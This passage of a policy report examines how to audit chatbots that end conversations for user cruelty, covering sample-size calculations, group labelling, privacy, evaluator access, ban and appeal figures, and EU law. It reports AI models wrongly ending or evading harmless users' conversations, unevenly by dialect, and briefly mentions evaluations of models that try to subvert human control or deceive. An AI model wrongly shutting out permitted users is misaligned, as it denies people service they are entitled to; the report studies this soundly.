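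|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Without a warning | 995,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 199 |

Two thirds of the abuse estimate is based on a single conversation. The data for the second row are consistent with anywhere from about 5 to 1,100 abusive conversations, so the provider should publish that range with the estimate.

### Comparing live exit rates

A provider can also compare how often the model ends conversations in each group, without anyone reading them. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) used a similar comparison for toxicity classifiers. False positive rates were of little use, because annotators had labelled only 2.5% of the 502 AAE tweets in one test set as harmless. The paper therefore added the ratio between the two dialects' flagging rates, which needs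 no labels. By convention, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 is acceptable.

For exits, such a ratio can only show where to look more closely, because only a review of the exits can determine whether they were justified. A ratio of 2 might reflect more abuse in one group, and rates could be equal even if the exits were wrongful in one group and justified in the other.

The comparison also needs a great many conversations. The number per group is approximately

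n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates of wrongful exits. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and 0.84 to an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting one that does. If the rates are 1 and 2 per 100,000, the bracket is about 0.00003 and the difference is 0.00001, so n is about 2.35 million. The auditor would expect about 24 wrongful exits in one group and 47 in the other.

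| Rates to tell apart | Conversations needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1.2 per 100,000 | About 43 million |
| 1 and 2 per 100,000 | About 2.35 million |
| 1 and 2 per 1,000 | About 23,500 |
| 1 and 2 per 100 | About 2,300 |

Extra data from a large group reduces the amount needed from the other group only up to a point. In the second row, the auditor would need about 1.6 million conversations from the group with the higher rate, even with unlimited conversations from the group with the lower rate.

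These figures assume that conversations are independent, but a model that misreads someone once will probably do so again. If each user contributes 20 conversations and outcomes for the same user have a correlation of 0.05, the requirement in the second row nearly doubles, to about 4.6 million per group.

A large provider may already have that many conversations, and its reviewers would need to read only the ones the model ended. An outsider would have to generate 4.7 million test conversations for the two groups. At one per second, that would take 54 days, and the conversations still wouldn't come from real users. If an outsider instead runs 3,000 harmless conversations and the model ends none of them, the true rate of wrongful exits could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the lower rate in the example. Outsiders can show that a model treats particular conversations unequally,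 but they need the provider's records to measure rare wrongful exits in everyday use.

### Warnings and near-exits

Warnings are a more practical early sign of bias than exits. According to Ensign and colleagues, Claude's instructions in July 2025 called for an explicit warning before an exit, so warnings should be more common. If a model wrongly warned 1% of harmless users in one group and 2% in another, about 2,300 conversations per group would usually reveal the gap, and an outsider could test that many. A provider could also notice the problem before the model ended many users' conversations.

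Auditors can learn even more from near-exits, in which the model almost leaves. Ensign and colleagues asked the model after each reply whether it wanted to continue. If an auditor does the same and can see the probabilities behind the model's answer, they show how close it came to leaving. An increase in the probability of leaving from 2% to 6% when the dialect changes would be visible even if the model never left. But the question itself can mislead, as Qwen's false exits showed, so auditors should confirm any gap with the real exit tool.

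Haq and Saldías's results show what auditors miss when they count only the final step. Of Gemma 3's 38 flat refusals, 15 went to users who said they were white, the most of any group. An audit that counted only these refusals would have missed the evasions, which were far more common and which users who said they were Black received more often.

Software that counts warnings also has to work in every language. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared models' refusal rates in ten African languages and English. The rates for African languages rose when the researchers replaced a standard evaluator with their own, perhaps partly because the new one could process longer texts in full. An apparent gap between languages may therefore come from the counting software rather than the chatbot.

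Equal warning rates don't guarantee equal exit rates, since a model might give one group fewer chances after the first warning. Warning rates are most useful for finding problems early, but an audit still needs to measure exits.

### Identifying groups of users

Any comparison between groups requires knowing who belongs to them, and chat services don't usually ask users about race, dialect or disability. The available substitutes all have drawbacks:

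| Source | Main errors | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect estimator | Misses people who switch dialects and can mistake slang for dialect | High, because it infers a sensitive trait without asking |
| Location | People in one place differ, and some hide their location | Low for countries, high for neighbourhoods |
| Language settings | Users may keep the default or write in another language | Low |
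| Volunteered data | People who answer may differ from those who don't | High if the provider stores answers with chats, though users agree to it |

Dialect estimators return a probability, so anyone using one has to choose a cut-off. Halevy and colleagues counted a tweet as AAE at a probability of 0.6, because the 0.8 cut-off used by the estimator's creators left too few tweets. They found similar patterns with both. An auditor of exits should report results at several cut-offs and check that the estimator works on chats, since people may write differently to a chatbot than on Twitter.

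Errors in group labels usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose the true rates of wrongful exits are 2 per 100,000 for AAE speakers and 1 per 100,000 for everyone else. If only 70% of the users labelled as AAE speakers actually speak AAE, and 5% of the other users also speak it, the measured rates become 1.7 and 1.05. Detecting that smaller gap takes about 5.1 million conversations per group instead of 2.35 million. Label errors can also exaggerate the gap for the group as a whole, because an estimator that labels only heavy users of the dialect as AAE speakers may select the users whom the model misreads most.

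Language settings and country are good enough for a first comparison between languages and cultures. They can't show whether a model misreads AAE, and none of the first three sources identifies disabled users reliably. For those comparisons, a panel of volunteers seems best. If each group had about 12,000 people who averaged 200 conversations a year, it would supply 2.4 million conversations annually. The provider could keep the volunteers' answers separate from their chats and release only totals. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to information about ethnicity and health, so the provider would normally need the volunteers' explicit consent.

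### Privacy and access for outsiders

Providers can study chat logs without having people read most of them. Anthropic's Clio tool uses a language model to summarise conversations, groups similar summaries and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. Ensign and colleagues used an open version, OpenClio, to help sort the chats that Qwen left. A similar analysis could show which topics and kinds of message come before exits. But if the summarising model mistakes banter for an insult, its summary will describe an insult, so people would still have to read a sample of the original chats to catch such errors.

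Published totals can also expose individuals when a group is small. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what a statistic can reveal about any one person by adding random noise. At a common setting, with each user counted at most once, the noise would typically shift a count by one or two exits. That hardly affects a comparison of 24 exits with 47, but it could make a count of two meaningless.

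The law offers outside researchers limited help. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including discrimination. These rules cover a chatbot only if regulators classify it, or its search function, as such a service. European users can also request their own data under the GDPR and donate it to researchers. Donated chats would provide real examples of wrongful exits but not a reliable estimate of how often they happen, because people whom a model has cut off have more reason to donate.

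In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the nonprofit METR would get employee-like access to assess risks. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions in set categories, including customer data. Transcripts of users' chats would probably count as customer data, so auditors studying exits under similar terms could publish totals but few examples.

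METR's first assessment under this arrangement concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a House of Commons committee that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

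OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as focusing first on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use", which leaves out conversations with the public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

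None of these assessments has fairness between users as a stated subject. The closest may be the work described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which includes testing model safeguards. An evaluator could treat wrongful exits as a safeguard failure, but the description doesn't require it. Still, a company that can give outsiders access to its training records could also let them study exits.

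### Figures a provider could publish

A provider could make most of these checks possible by publishing a short set of figures every quarter for each product and model version:

| Figure | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Numbers of conversations and users | Calculating rates |
| Exits by reason: user request, harmful request or cruelty | Separating abuse judgments from other exits |
| Warnings for hostility, and the share that led to exits | Finding problems early |
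| Reviewed exits for cruelty: justified, wrongful or contested | Estimating how many exits are wrongful |
| Estimated missed abuse, with its range | Finding false negatives |
| Disagreement between repeated runs and between versions on a fixed test set | Measuring consistency |
| Appeals received and upheld | Checking whether errors get corrected |

The provider should break down the live figures by language and country, and by dialect and disability where enough volunteers have agreed. It should also state how it identified each group. Small groups may need a year of data instead of a quarter's. An abusive user couldn't learn how to avoid an exit from these totals, so the risk of evasion is a weak reason to withhold them.

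## Notice, feedback and appeal

An audit may lead a provider to fix its model, but it does little for the person whose conversation the model has just ended. That person could get help in five ways:

- A warning gives the user a chance to change course before losing the conversation.
- A reason identifies the behaviour and the rule behind the decision.
- A way to carry on lets the user continue their work, whether or not the decision was right.
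- A feedback button lets the user complain, but nobody has to answer.
- An appeal obliges someone to decide whether the exit was justified.

### After an exit and after a ban

A user whose chat Claude has ended can carry on easily but has no announced way to appeal. A banned user can appeal but can't carry on. OpenAI's treatment of banned users is similar to Anthropic's:

| | Claude exit | Claude account ban | OpenAI account ban |
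|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Expected | Possible | Possible |
| Specific reason | Not promised | Not promised | Possible |
| Way to carry on | New chat or edited thread | None | None |
| Feedback button | Yes | None described | None described |
| Appeal | None announced | Yes | Yes |

The notice in Anthropic's illustration of an ended chat gives no reason. The user in the illustration had asked Claude to end the chat and needed no explanation, but Anthropic didn't describe a fuller notice for other cases. A user may be able to work out the reason from Claude's earlier warning, but one who was joking might still have to guess which message caused the problem.

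When a user rates a response, Anthropic stores the related conversation and can train models on it even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). The company may also use the feedback however it chooses, without any obligation to the user. Someone who clicks thumbs-down to protest a wrongful exit may therefore give up some privacy and never get a reply.

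A ban has much harsher consequences. Banned users can log in to reach an appeal form, and Anthropic's Safeguards team can then investigate. Anthropic warns that replies are slower than usual. Users can generally export their data, though Anthropic may restrict what they can download. It also forbids them to use another account to get around the ban. Users who have received only a warning can contest it by email.

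OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) commits the company to reversing a decision if an appeal succeeds, but says only that it "may notify" users of its reasons and "may reassess" a decision. Users can also appeal warnings, according to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* In the UK, OpenAI aims to review reports, appeals and complaints within 10 business days. Its published examples of enforcement include warnings, account restrictions and limits on sharing, but not the model ending a single conversation.

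### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

From January to June 2026, Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Anthropic (2026) gave much lower totals for the previous six months:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
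| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Bans overturned as a share of all bans | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Neither the 0.4% of bans overturned on appeal nor the 10.6% of appeals that succeeded is the rate at which Anthropic bans accounts wrongly. The 0.4% would be the error rate only if every ban that nobody appealed was correct and reviewers decided every appeal correctly. The 10.6% would be the error rate only if the users who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned. But people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than someone running thousands of spam accounts, who may open new ones instead.

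Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts in those six months if every unappealed ban was correct, and about 1.2 million if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. The true number could fall outside this range, because reviewers can reject a justified appeal or restore an account that broke the rules. Some appeals may also concern bans from the previous period, and Anthropic may not have decided the latest ones by the end of June. To estimate the error rate, reviewers would have to check a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed.

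The success rate of appeals roughly tripled between the two periods. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, judged appeals more generously, or banned a different mix of accounts. The company hasn't explained the change, and the totals fit all three explanations.

The figures contain even less information about exits. They cover bans for breaches of any Anthropic policy, including account creation from an unsupported country, and end more than four months before the rule against cruelty took effect on 12 November. An exit isn't a ban, so even an exit that Anthropic later recognised as wrongful would not appear in these totals.

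### Who appeals

Anthropic doesn't break down its appeals by country, language or any other group, so the figures can't show who uses the process or who succeeds. That gap matters because unequal rates of appeal can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a provider wrongly bans 1,000 people in each of two groups, and its reviewers restore half of the accounts whose owners appeal:

| | Group A | Group B |
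|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who appeal | 10% | 2% |
| Accounts restored | 50 | 10 |
| Wrongful bans that remain | 950 | 990 |

A provider that measured its mistakes by counting successful appeals would find five times as many in group A. It might then work on the wrong problem, because the original mistakes affected both groups equally and group B got less help afterwards.

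There are several reasons to expect such differences. To appeal, a user has to find the form, describe what happened and believe that somebody will read it. People who write in a second language may find the description hard to write, and if the model misread their ordinary style, a reviewer may misread the appeal in the same way. In *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI asks for communications in English and promises to reply in English, though this request appears beside instructions for public authorities and may not apply to ordinary appeals. OpenAI also warns that it can act against users who misuse its complaints process. It gives clearly unfounded notices as an example, but the warning could deter honest users who are unsure of their case.

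According to BSR's review of Meta, penalties from wrongful removals stayed on the accounts of users who had not appealed. Any group that appealed less would therefore have kept more of these penalties.

An appeal can also leave a user feeling that nobody listened. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter describes losing an account after pasting candidates' CVs into ChatGPT. The jobs involved authorised hacking, which the recruiter believes a classifier mistook for an attack. OpenAI rejected the appeal in a standard message that ruled out further requests, and the recruiter concluded that no person had read the appeal. This is one unverified report, and a reviewer could have read the case carefully and still sent a standard reply. But without a sentence about the CVs, the recruiter couldn't tell whether that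 had happened.

OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems can detect signs of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. Appeals are useful mainly because they let users supply the missing context.

### The EU Digital Services Act

In the European Union, some users have a legal right to reasons and an appeal. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, places different duties on different kinds of service:

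| Article | What the provider owes the user | Services covered |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | A clear and specific statement of reasons | Hosting services |
| 20 | A free internal complaints process | Online platforms |
| 21 | Access to an outside body that can settle the dispute | Online platforms |

Article 17 applies when a provider restricts a user because it considers their content illegal or contrary to its terms. Suspending an account counts as a restriction, according to activeMind.legal's guide to the law. The statement must also disclose whether the provider used automated tools to reach the decision.

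According to Bits of Freedom (2024), a Dutch digital rights organisation, the complaints process under Article 20 must be easy to use, timely and impartial. Qualified people must take part in the decision, so a provider can't leave it to algorithms alone, and the provider must reverse a measure that proves unjustified. If the user is still unhappy, Article 21 lets them take the dispute to a certified body of their choice, though that body's decisions don't bind the provider. This procedure shouldn't involve excessive costs, and users can still go to court, according to *User rights*, a guide from UKE, Poland's communications regulator.

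Ending a chat because the user was cruel restricts that user for breaking the provider's terms, so it resembles the decisions covered by Articles 17, 20 and 21 of the DSA. But the articles may not cover services that provide private chats. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which store what their users provide and also spread it to the public. A conversation that only the user and the model can see doesn't fit that description well, so these two articles probably don't apply to it. Article 17 is more likely to apply because it covers hosting services, which only need to store users' content, and a chat service does store conversations. Even so, it is uncertain whether a court or regulator would treat the chat as hosting.

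Anthropic takes a narrow view of what the DSA covers. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company accepts that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the DSA, but the overview doesn't list them. The enforcement it describes on covered services includes blocking web addresses through an outside search provider and taking action against accounts. It treats the judgment that Claude learns in training as a separate protection that also applies outside the DSA's scope. The overview doesn't mention exits, but Anthropic would probably consider them outside the DSA, since Claude decides on an exit within the conversation, using its own judgment. A ban has a stronger claim to legal protection than an exit, at least when it affects features that the DSA covers.

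OpenAI's DSA report for 2024 covers the more public parts of its service. The enforcement options it lists include disabling links to shared conversations, blocking search results and removing forum posts.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, such as assessing risks to fundamental rights. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider it an open question whether regulators will ever designate the chat function separately. They suggest that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function's risks, because the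 law also covers "related systems".

That assessment could eventually lead OpenAI to look for unequal treatment of its users. It would not give an individual user an appeal, because the appeal duties in Articles 20 and 21 fall on online platforms and ChatGPT is designated as a search engine. Claude has no such designation. Anthropic calculated that its EU audience was well below the 45 million threshold for designation in the six months to October 2025. Articles 17, 20 and 21 don't depend on that threshold.

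### Alternatives to an immediate exit

A provider can also prevent or soften wrongful exits without a formal appeal. The main options differ in cost and in whom they help:

| Remedy | Cost to the provider | Helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Very low | People who can easily change their tone | Misread users have to adapt |
| Clarifying question | Very low | People who are joking, writing fiction or testing | Cruel users can lie |
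| Timed pause | Low | Angry people who will calm down | Can shut out someone in crisis |
| Editable thread | Low | People with long conversations | The model may exit again |
| Second model | Moderate | People whom only the first model misreads | Models can share a mistake |
| Human review | High | People with styles unfamiliar to models | Slow, and reviewers can misread too |

A warning works only if the user can act on it. A programmer swearing about a broken build can stop, but a person who swears involuntarily can't, and a non-native writer may not know which phrase sounded rude. A speaker of African American English might switch to standard English to keep the model from ending the conversation. If that worked, the provider would not record an ended conversation, even though the user had to give up their own dialect because of the model's mistake.

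A clarifying question puts less of the burden on the user. The model could ask, "Are you joking, or are you angry with me?" and the user could answer in their own words. Asking is also the easiest way to learn the user's purpose, which Anthropic's rule depends on. Cruel users can claim to be joking, but believing them once exposes the model to only a few more messages. The question is less useful to someone in distress, who may take it as another sign that nobody is listening.

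Timed pauses already exist on Auren/Seren, a Claude-based subscription service for personal growth described by Ensign and colleagues. Its model can block a user permanently or for a period that it sets, though permanent blocks tend to follow only abuse or serious breaches of the terms. A timed block is harsher than a Claude exit because the user can't simply start a new conversation, and it could do real damage on a service where people discuss their personal problems. If the pause applied only to one thread, the user could seek help in another chat and return to the original later.

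Claude's editable threads protect a user's work better than a pause does, but they don't correct the misjudgment. The same model reads the edited branch, including the earlier messages, and may misread the user's style again. Editable threads also help people who know the software well more than those who don't.

A second model can check each exit before it takes effect. In the invented example at the start, a model ended 190 of 100,000 conversations, and 100 of those exits were wrongful. Suppose a second model recognised 60% of the harmless conversations and confirmed 90% of the abusive ones. That would leave 40 wrongful exits and 81 correct ones, raising the share of correct exits from 47% to 67%. The provider would need only 190 extra checks.

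The same check could make the outcome less equal. If each of two groups had 50 of the wrongful exits, and the second model recognised 80% of the harmless conversations in the first group but 40% in the second, 10 wrongful exits would remain in the first group and 30 in the second. A model from a different company might make different mistakes, since Fasching and Lelkes found that companies' systems disagreed widely about hate speech. But companies train their models on similar text, so the models may all share some misreadings of dialect.

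Human reviewers who know the user's dialect or language can catch mistakes that models share. Reviewing every exit could be expensive. A service with 100 million conversations a month and exits at the rate in the example would need about 200 full-time reviewers if each review took ten minutes. If users appealed only 3.5% of exits, the share of bans that Claude users appeal, seven reviewers could handle the appeals. Reviewing only appealed exits is much cheaper, but it doesn't help users who don't appeal.

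### Is a full appeal excessive?

For most exits, a full appeal looks excessive. The user can open a new chat in seconds, while an appeal might take days. By then, few people would still need the old thread. A reviewer would have to read a private conversation to reverse a decision that had little practical effect. Abusive users could also file appeals to waste reviewers' time.

This reasoning is persuasive for a single exit in a casual chat. It is weaker when the model keeps misreading the same person, because the same thing happens in a new chat. A new chat also doesn't withdraw the accusation of cruelty or restore work lost in Claude Code.

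A lighter process would cover most of these cases. The notice could identify the messages that led to the exit and include a button marked "This was a mistake". Clicking it would send the conversation to a second model, which could reopen the thread within seconds. Human reviewers would check a sample of these complaints, along with any from users who had complained repeatedly. Unlike with ordinary feedback, the provider would tell the user the outcome. Users should be able to request this review without agreeing to let the provider train on the conversation.

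Users need stronger protection when a decision has lasting consequences. If repeated exits can lead to a suspension, a user might ignore a wrongful exit because they can start a new chat, and learn only later that it counted against them. A person should therefore review each exit before the company counts it toward a suspension, even if the user never appealed.
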